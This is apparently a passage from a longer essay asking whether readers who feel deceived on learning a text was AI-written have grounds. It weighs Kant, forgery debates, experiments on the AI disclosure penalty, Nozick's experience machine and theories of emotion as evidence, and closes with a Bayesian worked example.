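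In section 42 of *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant described pleasure that depends on such a belief. Guests have come to enjoy the country air, but no nightingale lives nearby, so their host hides a boy in a thicket to imitate its song with a reed or rush in his mouth. The imitation is perfect, and the guests are delighted. Kant thought that once they realise it is a trick, none of them will put up for long with the song they had just found charming.

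The sound hasn't changed, so the guests must have been enjoying something else as well. Kant argues that we take a direct interest in natural beauty because nature produced it. In a similar example of his, someone secretly plants artificial flowers for a nature lover to find. On discovering the trick, the nature lover loses interest so completely that the flowers no longer seem beautiful.

An admired essay later found to be AI-written fits the pattern well. Its readers enjoyed the prose partly because they believed the writer had felt what it describes, and they may stop enjoying it when they lose that belief. On Kant's view, this change is not a sign of confusion. The guests in his example did like the sound, but they liked it because they falsely believed a nightingale was singing.

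The comparison fails in two ways, however. Kant's guests got a human being when they wanted nature, and he explains their reaction by our interest in nature. That can't show why readers of the essay should care that a machine wrote it instead of a human being, which needs a separate argument, such as Sacasas's. Kant also seems too confident about what people will feel. A guest might admire the boy's performance and ask for an encore, just as some readers of AI text are impressed that a machine can write so well.

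### Forged paintings and admired essays

Philosophers of art have argued about a similar shock in cases of forgery. In 1937 the critic Abraham Bredius hailed a newly found painting of Christ at Emmaus as a masterpiece by Johannes Vermeer. The Dutch painter Han van Meegeren confessed in 1945 that he had painted it. Denis Dutton observes in *Artistic Crimes* that such cases make critics look ridiculous. The painting looks the same after the confession as before, so people suspect that the critics had praised it for the wrong reasons.

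Alfred Lessing argued in *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?*, reprinted in Dutton (1983), *The Forger's art*, that whether a painting is a forgery is a fact about its history, like who has owned it or what it cost, and doesn't affect how beautiful it is. He concluded that critics who had praised the fake Vermeer should have stood by their judgement. He did fault the forgery for its lack of originality, but he considered this a failing in the history of art, not an aesthetic one. Vermeer's way of painting was an achievement in the seventeenth century because it was new, and Van Meegeren was only repeating it in the twentieth.

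Lessing would presumably say the same to admirers of the Fyodor essay. Its rhythm and images have not changed since they read it, and the commenter who wanted to hate it but couldn't was being more honest than someone who now finds it ugly. This is a good answer to readers who claim that the prose became worse when they learned an AI wrote it. They could still object that the essay is derivative, but an imitation of Dostoevsky would also be derivative if a person had written it.

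But his argument suits paintings better than essays. A viewer can admire the light on a tablecloth without any view about the painter's life. A reader of a personal essay is usually responding to the writer's experience as well as to the sentences, so if nobody had the experience, the essay's content is different, not only its history. Bredius was wrong about who painted the forgery but right that a skilled painter had, whereas a reader fooled by a wholly generated essay is wrong to believe that a person wrote it.

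Nelson Goodman, whose essay on authenticity appears in the same collection, questioned the assumption that a forgery looks the same after it is exposed. Knowing that two pictures differ in origin gives us a reason to look for differences, and we can train ourselves to see them. People who compare van Meegeren's paintings with Vermeer's can now easily tell them apart, though experts once failed to. If Goodman is right, Romero's second reading of the Fyodor essay may well have been more accurate than his first.

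Dutton gave the forger's defenders a more fundamental reply. He argued that every work of art is a kind of performance, the result of someone solving problems and overcoming obstacles, and that we can't understand a work without some idea of what its maker achieved. In his example, a listener raves about a pianist's speed on a recording of Liszt, then learns from a friend that the engineers sped up the tape. The sounds are the same, but the listener had been admiring a feat that never took place. For Dutton, the important question is therefore whether the performance has been represented correctly. The recording isn't a forgery in the usual sense, but like a forgery, it misrepresents an achievement.

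Dutton's account comes closest to explaining what goes wrong with an undisclosed AI essay. Readers who admired the essay thought a writer had found its images by paying close attention to life, and had cut and reworked the sentences. If a model produced it in a minute, they were giving credit for work that nobody did. On Dutton's account, disclosure would fix this, because readers can judge the actual achievement if the publisher states plainly what the person and the model each did. The account therefore doesn't support objections to labeled AI writing.

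Dutton's argument also has limits. Pianists' speed impresses listeners because they roughly understand the physical constraints on playing. Much of what people value in an essay isn't a feat, so the argument is strongest for virtuoso prose and weakest for explanation. The person behind an AI essay may also have achieved something by choosing the subject, rejecting nineteen drafts and recognising the twentieth as good. Readers who take that person for a stylist are mistaken, but they might have admired the editing if they had known about it.

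A forgery can also affect people beyond its admirers. *Forgery and Aesthetic Understanding* argues that philosophers have looked for the harm too narrowly in the forged work. People properly rely on acknowledged experts to learn what is worth valuing in art, so an undetected forgery can distort their understanding of other works. Ted Gioia's annual list guides its readers much as such an expert would. Someone who studied it to learn what close observation looks like in writing, and who took the Fyodor essay as a model, might have wondered why her own slowly written drafts didn't sound like that.

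## What experiments show about the reaction

Gioia and Romero are professional writers who had publicly recommended the Fyodor essay, so their reactions may not be typical. Since 2023, researchers have tested thousands of ordinary readers for a disclosure penalty, a drop in how people rate a work or its author once they learn that AI was used to make it.

Such a penalty can reflect a lower opinion of the text, a dislike of AI or a feeling of being misled. Most experiments change only the label on a text, which can't reveal much about deception because a reader who sees "written by AI" on a story knows AI wrote it. To test for deception, researchers must vary how openly the author admits using AI while keeping the AI's role the same, and few have done so.

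### The same text under different labels

*Ignorance Is Bliss?* (Vinuales, 2025), the experiment closest to ordinary blogging, compared what consumers thought of a blog with and without a note about its authorship. When AI had generated the blog, people who saw a note saying so had a worse attitude towards it and found it less useful than people who saw no note. When a person had written it, the note made no difference. These are ratings of the blog, so they reflect perceived quality and perhaps dislike of AI. The experiment is also the most thinly reported. The conference abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the drop, so it is hard to rely much on this result alone.

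Other researchers have studied creative writing far more thoroughly. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. The researchers preregistered every experiment, publishing their plans before they collected data. Participants read and rated a poem or a piece of prose. Some were told that an AI model had written it, and others that a person had. ChatGPT had actually written the text in all but the last experiment. Mentioning AI lowered ratings by an average of 6.2 percent, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. On a seven-point scale, that would lower a rating of 5 to about 4.7.

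The penalty was small, but the team couldn't get rid of it. Raj says in Dolan (2026), *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, that they really tried to "break" it. The paper's *Online Appendix* describes the attempts. The researchers switched between first and third person and between poems and prose, and replaced human characters with animals, aliens and robots. Aliens reduced the penalty in one experiment but not in the next. Asking 3,590 people to judge either a piece's artistry or its objective quality and coherence made no difference, nor did having people first read an article about AI's impressive emotional abilities. Giving the AI a name, gender and picture seemed to increase the penalty in an experiment with 864 people, but two attempts to repeat that result failed.

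Presenting the writing as joint work between a person and an AI didn't noticeably raise ratings either. In the last experiment, 1,572 people read short stories that had won a writing competition between 2018 and 2022. Those who believed an AI had written the story rated its appeal 0.393 points lower than those who believed a person had. The drop was 0.390 points for those who believed a person had written it using AI.

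Raj and colleagues think perceived authenticity explains the penalty. In every experiment where they measured it, the penalty was no longer statistically detectable once they accounted for how authentic people found the writing. But someone may call a story inauthentic because its author hid something, or because they think a machine has no feelings to express. Each participant also gave both ratings in one sitting, so the statistics can't establish that one judgement caused the other. The researchers asked about effort, eeriness and threats to people's identity, but not about feeling deceived.

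The researchers tested actual behaviour once, by letting participants give up a ten-cent bonus to read another piece. The AI label had no detectable effect on how many accepted. This is only weak evidence that readers penalise AI writing in what they say but not in what they do, because in that experiment a plain AI label didn't detectably lower the story's appeal either.

Haoran Chu, a professor of public relations, got a similar result by swapping the labels on stories by ChatGPT and a human author. Live Science's *We are instinctively turned off by stories labeled 'AI-generated'* reports that people who thought AI had written a story said they were less engaged by it and found more in it to disagree with, whoever had actually written it.

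Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, turned from stories to opinions. Their participants read a work email or a social media post in which someone called JT took a positive view of remote work. Only after reading it did they learn that JT had written it alone, that JT had used a tool such as ChatGPT to refine it, or that an AI tool had written it without any oversight from JT. They then rated how trustworthy JT seemed and how likely they were to use the information in forming their own opinion. The average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, were:

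| Stated author | Trust in JT (post) | Trust in JT (email) | Would use it (post) | Would use it (email) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.59 | 5.53 | 5.20 | 5.55 |
| JT with AI help | 4.80 | 5.38 | 4.74 | 5.46 |
| AI alone | 4.15 | 4.11 | 4.30 | 4.23 |

These figures come from the 547 people who correctly remembered who had written the text. More people failed that check in the AI groups than in the human group, but the results held when the researchers included all 642 participants.

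AI help lowered trust in JT by about 0.8 points for the social media post but made no significant difference for the email. People may see a post as more of a personal statement, or they may be used to AI in office email. Participants also rated themselves about a point less likely to use the information if AI alone had written it. The text was short and argued for a familiar position, so they could have judged it on its merits, as people should if argument is like a crossbow. But they did have one good reason to trust JT less, because they couldn't tell whether JT agreed with the text if JT hadn't even overseen it.

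Sahebi and colleagues also asked participants for their general views. On average, participants rated the importance of disclosing AI help at 5.40 out of 7. They rated the effect of such a disclosure on their view of a text at 4.17, where 4 meant no change. So people want to know about AI use and don't expect to hold it against the writer, though participants in the experiment often did. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the question was about AI help, while the largest penalties were for text that AI had written alone.

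How a text affects people can also differ from what they say they would do with it. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages changed people's views just as much with an AI label as with a label naming a human expert, even though most participants believed the labels. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) similarly reports that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that.

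### Rating the sender

The penalty is much larger when people rate the sender of a message. Zhu and Molnar, who found that people rarely suspect AI use unless prompted, showed participants a message from someone called Alex. ChatGPT wrote all the messages. Depending on the group, Alex was thanking a close friend, applying for a job as a nanny or a data analyst, or giving a colleague feedback. After reading the message, some groups learned about its origin. All participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and thoughtfulness.

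Zhu and Molnar combined the ten ratings into a score on which zero is the average. Alex scored 0.39 when participants believed Alex had written the message and −0.94 when they believed AI had. This gap is 1.69 times the standard deviation of individual ratings. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 95 percent of participants who believed Alex wrote the message would have rated Alex above the AI group's average. The score was 0.43 when the researchers told participants nothing, and 0.13 when they reminded participants that AI might have written the message. That last score implies that these participants put the chance of AI at only about one in five.

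These results show how much a sender can gain by not disclosing the use of AI, though they don't measure how deceived anyone felt. Almost all of Alex's good impression depended on participants believing that Alex had written the words. Participants also thought their own friends, relatives and close colleagues were less likely than the general public to write messages with AI. But the experiment used an extreme case, in which Alex generated the whole message and changed nothing. Someone who supplied the thoughts and edited the draft might lose much less.

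Some participants explained their first impressions in terms close to betrayal. One wrote that they would be "very upset and hurt" that Alex hadn't taken the time to thank them himself after everything they had done for him. In PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*, Molnar says that handing deeply personal communication to AI "may even feel like a betrayal". That is a reasonable reading of such comments, but the ten traits didn't include betrayal. The upset participant objected to Alex's lack of effort, and might have been just as hurt if he had admitted using AI in the first line.

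A low rating can also mean that people have become unsure about the sender. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) ran two studies with 399 people, who read short descriptions of someone sending a message. When a label said that AI had assisted, participants thought the message showed less about the sender's moral character, but they didn't necessarily view the sender negatively. This is what one would expect if a thoughtful letter is evidence of character because it takes effort to write. Some of Zhu and Molnar's participants were more negative and called Alex lazy and insincere.

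There is less evidence about video. *Through the Looking-Glass* (Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,000 people watched short clips of speakers who were either lying or telling the truth. In some clips, AI was used to retouch the speaker, replace the background or substitute an avatar. These changes reduced viewers' trust in the speakers and their confidence in their own judgements. Every clip was based on a real speaker, so the experiments can't show how viewers react on learning that a video's subject, such as the rabbits on a trampoline, never existed.

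People's reactions also depend on whether they can see a good reason for using AI. Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, worked with a school district that was redrawing its school zones. They used AI to turn 2,480 community comments into 124 first-person stories, each combining what several people had said, and human reviewers checked the results. Participants in a controlled experiment criticised the use of AI to write the stories, but people in the district broadly accepted it because somebody had to summarise all that feedback. Most experiments on the disclosure penalty give no such reason, so participants can assume that the author was lazy.

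### When someone else reveals it

Researchers can separate the effect of concealment from the effect of AI use by comparing authors who admit using AI with authors whose use is revealed some other way. Schilke and Reimann (2025) made this comparison in *The Transparency Dilemma*, as part of 13 experiments on trust in people who use AI, including supervisors, subordinates and professors. Verdict reports a total sample of over 5,000 people, while Dibia's paper on book reviews reports more than 3,000.

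People trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether or not disclosure was mandatory. Gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work, didn't prevent the drop, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. But Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the person disclosed it.

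In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues (2025) compared early and late disclosure more directly. In December 2024 they showed 1,500 US adults four social media posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) about melanoma, strep throat, antibiotics and hearing loss. The posts were real and, as far as the researchers knew, involved no AI. Some participants saw a badge and caption on each post saying that AI had generated or edited it. Others saw no label, but after the last post the researchers told them that, according to recent news reports, the CDC had been using AI to make posts like these and had decided not to disclose it.

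On a seven-point scale, participants who learned late that the CDC had used AI trusted the agency half a point less than those who saw labels from the start. Since both groups had heard about the AI use, most of this difference was probably a reaction to the concealment. Early labels lowered the posts' own credibility by less, 0.18 points. Long and colleagues conclude that early labels hurt the message but not the agency's reputation, and that late disclosure hurts the agency. This is the clearest experimental evidence that readers object to the concealment of AI use as well as to the use itself.

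But the study has two weaknesses. First, the late announcement said, citing the news, that the CDC had chosen to hide its AI use, which makes the matter sound like a scandal. Participants might have reacted less strongly to a neutral note. Second, Long and colleagues infer that people perceived intentional deception, but they asked only how trustworthy and transparent the CDC seemed. Someone can calmly decide that an agency that hides one thing may hide others, without feeling lied to.

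The early labels also seemed to reduce learning. People who saw them had about 17 percent lower *odds* of answering a question correctly (a regression coefficient of −0.19). Since participants as a whole answered about 79 percent of the questions correctly, that is a drop of only about three percentage points. The paper overstates the effect when it describes these people as retaining 17 percent less information.

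Much of this evidence is at least two years old. Raj and colleagues ran their experiments between March 2023 and June 2024, and Zhu and Molnar surveyed people's AI use in November 2024. Schilke and Reimann say in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* that it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI becomes more common and perhaps more reliable.

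### Suspicion in the wild

Outside experiments, readers often have to guess whether a text is AI-written. In Dibia's study of critical Amazon reviews, 36 reviews clearly accused a book of being AI-written. Eight of these mainly cited its prose style, seven cited its shallow or generic content, and another seven gave no evidence. Only a few had firmer grounds, with four pointing to visible signs of AI, such as strange pictures in a colouring book, and three doubting that the author existed.

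Two of the accusations must have been wrong because they concerned books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Reviewers who flagged AI also complained much more about shallow content than other critical reviewers did, so their reviews mostly record disappointment with quality. The complaints about nonexistent authors come closest to a charge of deception.

Suspicion didn't visibly affect sales. The accused books had slightly better sales ranks than the others, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The most accused book averaged 4.1 stars from 4,603 reviews, even though half of its most prominent critical reviews said AI had written it. Most of its buyers were evidently satisfied. Dibia looked for accusations only in reviews of one to three stars, so the study can't show how satisfied readers would feel if they learned that AI had written a book they liked.

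Developers who read technical blogs sound much angrier. An anonymous online survey in June 2026 asked how they respond when a post seems AI-written or AI-assisted. Of the 668 respondents, 85 percent gave the highest rating for how much it mattered to them. About 78 percent said they leave the page at once, 71 percent avoid the author in future, and 57 percent try to downvote the post. Only 23 percent said they would respond differently if the author were a non-native English speaker using AI to help with the language.

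We can't generalise these percentages to all developers, because the survey's organiser recruited respondents through posts on X, Bluesky and LinkedIn, and people who already hated AI writing had the most reason to click. The main question also didn't separate dislike of AI from a sense of deception. One respondent did connect the two, writing that they react most strongly when they expected expertise or a real opinion and feel fooled. But most respondents say they stop reading as soon as they suspect AI, so, like Paul Graham with his founders' emails, they notice it before they have had time to enjoy the text.

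### Reading first and finding out later

The most puzzling reaction comes from people who enjoyed a work, believed a person had made it, and then learned otherwise. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, came closest to reproducing this situation. They gave 261 people in Japan four texts each and asked what they thought of the author. They then told participants what share of the text, from 0 to 100 percent, was supposedly AI-generated or AI-edited, and highlighted those sentences. Participants answered the same questions again and explained any changes. OpenAI's GPT-4o had actually written all 18 texts, and the researchers had chosen the highlighted sentences at random.

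Participants' opinions of the writer fell further as the stated share of AI text rose. They rated the writer as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable, and were less keen on future contact. Social writing, such as a thank-you letter or an email to an old friend, did worse than factual writing, such as an encyclopedia entry. On a seven-point scale, its writers lost about half a point more per question on likability and a third of a point more on trust. They lost less on competence. The researchers grouped a blog post about a book with an academic essay and a policy report. Writers in that group did no worse on trust and likability than writers of factual texts.

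The participants' explanations are more revealing than their ratings. Nakano and colleagues sorted 929 comments into nine themes, none of which was deception. The most common negative theme was doubt about the author's credibility and expertise (144 comments). Others included a mechanical or unnatural style (132), the author's lack of effort (103), the use of AI on the wrong occasion (82) and a loss of human warmth (71). One participant said a persuasive text had seemed well written, but that learning about the AI "made it feel like it lacked a soul", which is a complaint about something missing from the text rather than an accusation of lying.

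By contrast, some participants praised the author's skill and sincerity when told that a text was written without AI, although GPT-4o had written that text too.

The missing theme counts somewhat against the idea that learning about AI authorship is enough to make people feel deceived. But the experiment gave participants little cause to feel that way. The author was fictitious and had made them no promises, and the researchers revealed the AI's supposed role within minutes. Participants were reading for pay, not because they had chosen a writer they liked. They knew after the first text what the study was about, so the later announcements can't have been much of a surprise. Answering the same questions twice may have encouraged them to change their answers. Because they rated the author, the results don't show whether anyone enjoyed a text less afterwards.

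A better test would let people choose a blog post, read it without a label, and record how much they enjoyed it and whether they had pictured a person writing it. One group would then learn that AI had written the post and answer separate questions about whether the writing now seemed worse, whether they objected to AI, and whether they thought the publisher had misled them. Another group would learn that the named author had secretly paid a ghostwriter. If both groups felt equally misled, the false byline would be the likely cause, but if the AI group reacted much more strongly, that would suggest AI itself was a large part of the problem. A third group could learn that the blog's About page had mentioned the AI all along, as Fyodor's did.

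## Whether the feeling is evidence of what matters

Suppose researchers ran that experiment and most readers said that the publisher had misled them. The publisher could still reply that people have all sorts of feelings, and that being upset about a blog post proves nothing about it. People who take the reaction seriously can answer with an argument in four steps:

1. Many people feel wronged when they learn that AI produced a work they had taken for a person's.
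2. When people feel wronged, that is some evidence of a real wrong or loss.
3. Nothing in this case cancels that evidence.
4. So a work's origin, or honesty about it, probably matters.

People often treat feelings as evidence. If several friends feel belittled after talking to the same colleague, you start to suspect the colleague, even if none of them can quote an offensive remark.

The first step is true, though we don't know how common the feeling is. Complaints are easy to find, but deception wasn't among the themes that Nakano and colleagues found in their participants' comments. The third step fails if the feeling has a suspect cause, such as simple prejudice against machines. Also, the "some evidence" in the second step isn't enough to support the "probably" in the fourth. For example, a wet pavement is some evidence of a burst pipe, but the cause is usually rain.

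### Why it hurts to find out

One objection to the second step is that the hurt feeling is the only harm, so it can't be evidence of another one. The reader was happy until she found out, so on this view she would have lost nothing if nobody had told her.

In *Death*, Nagel (1970) asked whether death can be bad for people who are no longer there to mind it. He considered a general version of this objection, that what you don't know can't hurt you. He pointed out that if this were true, a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back would suffer no misfortune as long as he never found out. Nor would it be a misfortune for him if, after his death, people came to believe that his brother had written the books that made him famous.

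In a 1979 version of the essay, Nagel wrote that the natural view is that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy "because it is bad to be betrayed". He was rejecting the idea that betrayal and deception are bad because people suffer when they learn of them. He thought the natural view had the advantage of explaining why the suffering is reasonable. If the pain of finding out were the only bad thing about a betrayal, the person would have nothing to be upset about.

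Readers who feel deceived seem to think the deception injured them, rather than finding out about it. They direct their anger at the publisher, not at whoever broke the news. Ted Gioia, for example, thanked Ruth Gaskovski for telling him about the Fyodor essay.

But Nagel's point doesn't show that the feeling is accurate. A superstitious hotel guest might be unhappy to learn that the floor marked 14 is really the thirteenth. He is unhappy because he thinks thirteen is unlucky, and he would deny that his unhappiness makes it unlucky. He has correctly described how his feeling depends on his belief, but the belief is false. Nagel's example was betrayal, which almost everyone already agrees is bad. People disagree about whether undisclosed AI authorship is more like betrayal or the thirteenth floor.

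### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) argued that people care about what is real as well as how their lives feel. He imagined a machine that could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. You would really be floating in a tank, but you wouldn't know it. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life. He expected people to refuse, and thought this showed that something matters to us besides our experiences. He suggested that we may want to live our own lives "in contact with reality".

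A passage Nozick published in 1989 is closer to a deceived reader's situation. It describes a man who is proud of his art and happy with his family, although his critics and friends only pretend to admire the work and his children secretly detest him. Few of us would want such a life for our own children, however pleasant it felt. The man takes pleasure in these things because he believes they are real, and he wants them to be real. A reader who is moved by an essay about dread because she believes somebody felt it is in a similar position, on a much smaller scale. Nozick added that contact with reality matters whether or not we want it, and that we want it because it matters. Nagel gave the same order of explanation for betrayal.

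According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the most convincing form of the argument against the machine is an inference to the best explanation. Reality matters to a great many people, and the best explanation is that it is valuable. The argument about AI authorship has the same form. Many readers feel deceived, and the best explanation is supposed to be that they have something worth reacting to. In Church Life Journal's *The Experience Machine Thought Experiment Expanded*, the philosopher Joseph Vukov compares our revulsion at the machine to a dead canary in a coal mine, which reveals that something is wrong. But miners had good reason to trust canaries, because they knew that bad air killed the birds. We need a similar reason to trust revulsion, and other explanations of it have to be less likely.

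Experimenters have tested another explanation, that people refuse the machine because of "status quo bias", an unreasonable preference for the life they already have. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's original question to 79 students, and 66 (84 percent) preferred reality. Felipe De Brigard reversed the question, asking people to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave it. Rowland (2017) reports in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that 87 percent preferred to stay when the life outside was in a maximum-security prison, and 50 percent when it was a millionaire's life in Monaco.

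The Monaco result is a problem for Nozick because half of the participants turned down a life that was both real and luxurious. The prison result is a much smaller problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the 13 percent who chose to leave as evidence of status quo bias, but people can prefer a comfortable illusion to prison without being biased. Weijers also notes that only 24 people answered that version. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still holds that status quo bias and risk aversion may influence these choices.

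Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine. Nearly all his best experiences happened there. About 55 percent of participants thought Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life. Rowland objected that people who value reality could still give this answer, because Boris would be so much happier in the machine. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality.

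The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says Rowland made a serious mistake by not letting participants answer that the two lives were equally good. But he had asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. People who didn't care would also have split roughly evenly between the two lives. His reply seems good enough. Together, the experiments suggest that most people value reality but many would give it up for a large enough gain in happiness, and that Nozick's original question makes the preference for reality look stronger than it is.

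People also seem to object more when they would lose more contact with reality. In a study that the encyclopedia describes, Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel wonderful but lets them still perceive the world as it is. The share choosing pleasure rose from 29 to 53 percent. Someone who reads an unlabelled AI post loses far less contact with reality than someone in the machine, since she may be wrong only about who wrote it. Nozick thought the machine's pleasures would be quite acceptable in limited doses, but he was imagining people who choose to plug in, and the reader of an unlabelled post has made no such choice. The thought experiment therefore supports her wish for a real writer, but it doesn't show that one post matters very much.

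De Brigard's method of reversing the question also applies to AI. Readers grew up with human writing, so they may simply prefer what they are used to. But suppose someone subscribes to a news summary because it is advertised as written by software, without human opinions, and then learns that an employee has been writing it all along. She would probably feel misled too, even though she got the more familiar kind of writing. If so, a preference for the familiar can't be the whole explanation, and people care at least partly about honesty about origin.

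### What a feeling can tell you

Most philosophers who study emotions now regard them as useful sources of knowledge about what matters to us, according to the handbook chapter *Can Emotions Provide Knowledge, Justification, or Understanding?* They disagree about how emotions give us this knowledge, and the disagreement affects how much evidence a reader's feeling of being wronged provides.

Tappolet (2016), in *Emotion and Perception*, argues that emotions are a kind of perceptual experience. Just as sight can show you that a poppy is blue, fear can show you that a dog is dangerous. Emotions can also be mistaken, as when someone fears a harmless dog. Tappolet concludes that judgements based on emotions are prima facie justified, meaning that it is reasonable to hold them until something counts against them. On this account, a reader who resents a publisher has some reason to think the publisher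 wronged her, even before she can explain how.

Emotions, like optical illusions, can persist after we have decided they are wrong. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal after you have measured them. Similarly, a reader might accept that nobody treated her badly and still feel that somebody did. This conflict doesn't show whether the feeling or the judgement is mistaken. Tappolet points out that someone who is afraid on a street at night, after judging that there is nothing to fear, may have misjudged the street and been right to be afraid.

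But emotions also depend on what we see or believe. If you fear that a friend was hurt in an accident, you stop being afraid when you hear he is fine. In the same way, a reader's resentment usually depends on believing that the publisher hid something. Gaskovski could have believed that about Fyodor only until she found his About page. Emotions can also be too strong for the situation. In an example Tappolet borrows from the philosopher C. D. Broad, intense fear suits a furious bull but not a mildly irritated cow. Someone who feels violated by an unsigned guide to kettles may be right that the publisher should have labelled it and still be far too upset.

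*Affective justification* (Harrison, 2021) describes growing support among philosophers for the idea that a person's anger can justify their belief that someone has wronged them, unless something counts against it. The idea is more plausible where people have had a chance to learn when anger is called for. Adults have decades of experience with friends who lie and colleagues who take credit for others' work, but only a few years with AI-generated prose, and they seldom find out whether their suspicions about it were correct.

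Michael Brady thinks that theories like Tappolet's give emotions too much credit for justifying judgements about value and too little for helping us check them. *Emotional Insight* (Brady 2016) argues that an emotion is never enough by itself to justify such a judgement. If you see a car in the outside lane, you don't normally need any further reason to believe it is there. But if a bull in a field frightens you, you look more closely to find out whether it is dangerous, and fear helps by holding your attention on the bull. Brady writes that "we feel the need for justification" and go looking for facts that bear on whether the emotion was correct (quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book).

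On Brady's account, a reader who feels deceived has a reason to investigate, and what she finds matters more than the feeling. The essay on GitHub about unlabelled messages illustrates this. Its author felt deceived and worked out what recipients can't learn from a message the sender didn't write. That explanation can convince people who have never had the feeling. Brady thinks emotions can lead us to an understanding we often wouldn't reach without them.

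He also warns that people feeling a strong emotion tend to look for reasons that confirm it. That may be partly why Alberto Romero noticed clichés in the Fyodor essay only on his second reading.

Brady's view weakens the second step of the argument but doesn't refute it, because something can be evidence without being enough to justify a conclusion. A sounding smoke alarm is some evidence of fire, even though burnt toast can also set it off.

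Allan Gibbard argues that to call something good or bad is to say which feelings about it are warranted. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, he writes that to call an action admirable is to say that admiring it is warranted. In his 1990 book *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*, he says that to call an act wrong is, roughly, to say that it would be warranted for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry.

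If Gibbard is right, whether the publisher did wrong and whether anger at the publisher is warranted are the same question. A publisher can't consistently agree that readers are right to be angry and deny having done anything wrong. But being angry doesn't make readers' anger warranted, and they can't cite the claim that it is warranted as independent evidence of a wrong, because on Gibbard's view the two claims are the same. They still need to point to something the publisher did. In *Morality and the Bearing of Apt Feelings on Wise Choices*, which builds on Gibbard's work, Howard Nye likewise leaves it to ethical argument to decide which considerations make an act wrong.

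Of these accounts, Brady's best fits the reaction to AI authorship, because nobody yet knows how reliable the feeling is. Tappolet's is more plausible when the feeling is familiar. For example, someone whose partner answers a heartfelt message with a chatbot's reply already knows how it feels when a partner doesn't listen, and has good reason to trust the hurt.

### Whether a feeling fits and whether it is good to have

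Whichever account is right, we need to know what would make a feeling correct. Philosophers call an emotion fitting when its object has the feature that the emotion presents it as having, as fear fits danger. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish this from whether the emotion is good to feel, and call it the "moralistic fallacy" to conclude that an emotion doesn't fit just because feeling it would be wrong. Envy, for example, may fit when a rival has something good that you lack, even if you think envying people is wrong.

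People on both sides of the argument about AI writing can easily make this kind of mistake. Telling an upset reader that life is too short to be angry about a blog post may be excellent advice, but it doesn't show that the blogger was honest. Similarly, if anger about AI-generated prose falls unfairly on people who write in a second language, that is a good reason to be careful about whom one accuses, but it has no bearing on whether a particular publisher misled anyone.

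The opposite mistake is to argue that outrage is justified because it keeps publishers honest. If it does, we have a reason to want readers to be outraged, but no evidence that a given publisher has wronged them. If a rival newsletter offered you a thousand dollars to resent a blogger, you would have a reason to feel resentment if you could manage it, but that wouldn't mean the blogger had done anything wrong. This distinction is especially important for Gibbard's theory, where "warranted" has to mean something like "fitting" and exclude reasons that only make a feeling useful.

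"I feel lied to" can express any mixture of resentment, disappointment and embarrassment. Resentment fits only if somebody has treated you badly, disappointment if something you hoped for is missing, and embarrassment if you have made yourself look foolish. A reader of the Fyodor essay who missed the About page has weak grounds for resentment, but if she had hoped that a person had lived through what the essay describes, her disappointment may still fit.

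### A worked example

A reader can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much feeling deceived should change their opinion of a publisher, as in the earlier example of the video and the mayor. The numbers here are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

Imagine 200 cases in which a reader learns that AI wrote something. In 100 of them the publisher really did wrong the reader, and the other 100 are innocent. Before hearing how a reader feels, you should therefore put the probability of a wrong at 0.5. Now suppose that readers feel wronged in 80 percent of the real wrongs and 40 percent of the innocent cases. That makes 80 + 40 = 120 readers who feel wronged, and 80 of them are right. If *W* is a real wrong and *F* is the feeling,

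*P*(*W* | *F*) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3.

The feeling has raised the probability of a real wrong from one half to two thirds. If readers felt wronged equally often with and without a real wrong, the probability would stay at one half, whether that rate was 5 percent or 95 percent. However common or strong the feeling is, it is evidence of a wrong only if people have it more often when there is one.

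The starting probability also matters. Someone who begins by thinking that one case in five involves a real wrong should raise that estimate only to one in three. They can agree that the feeling is evidence and still think the publisher is probably innocent. The argument's "probably" therefore needs other support, such as what the byline implied and what the reader was relying on.

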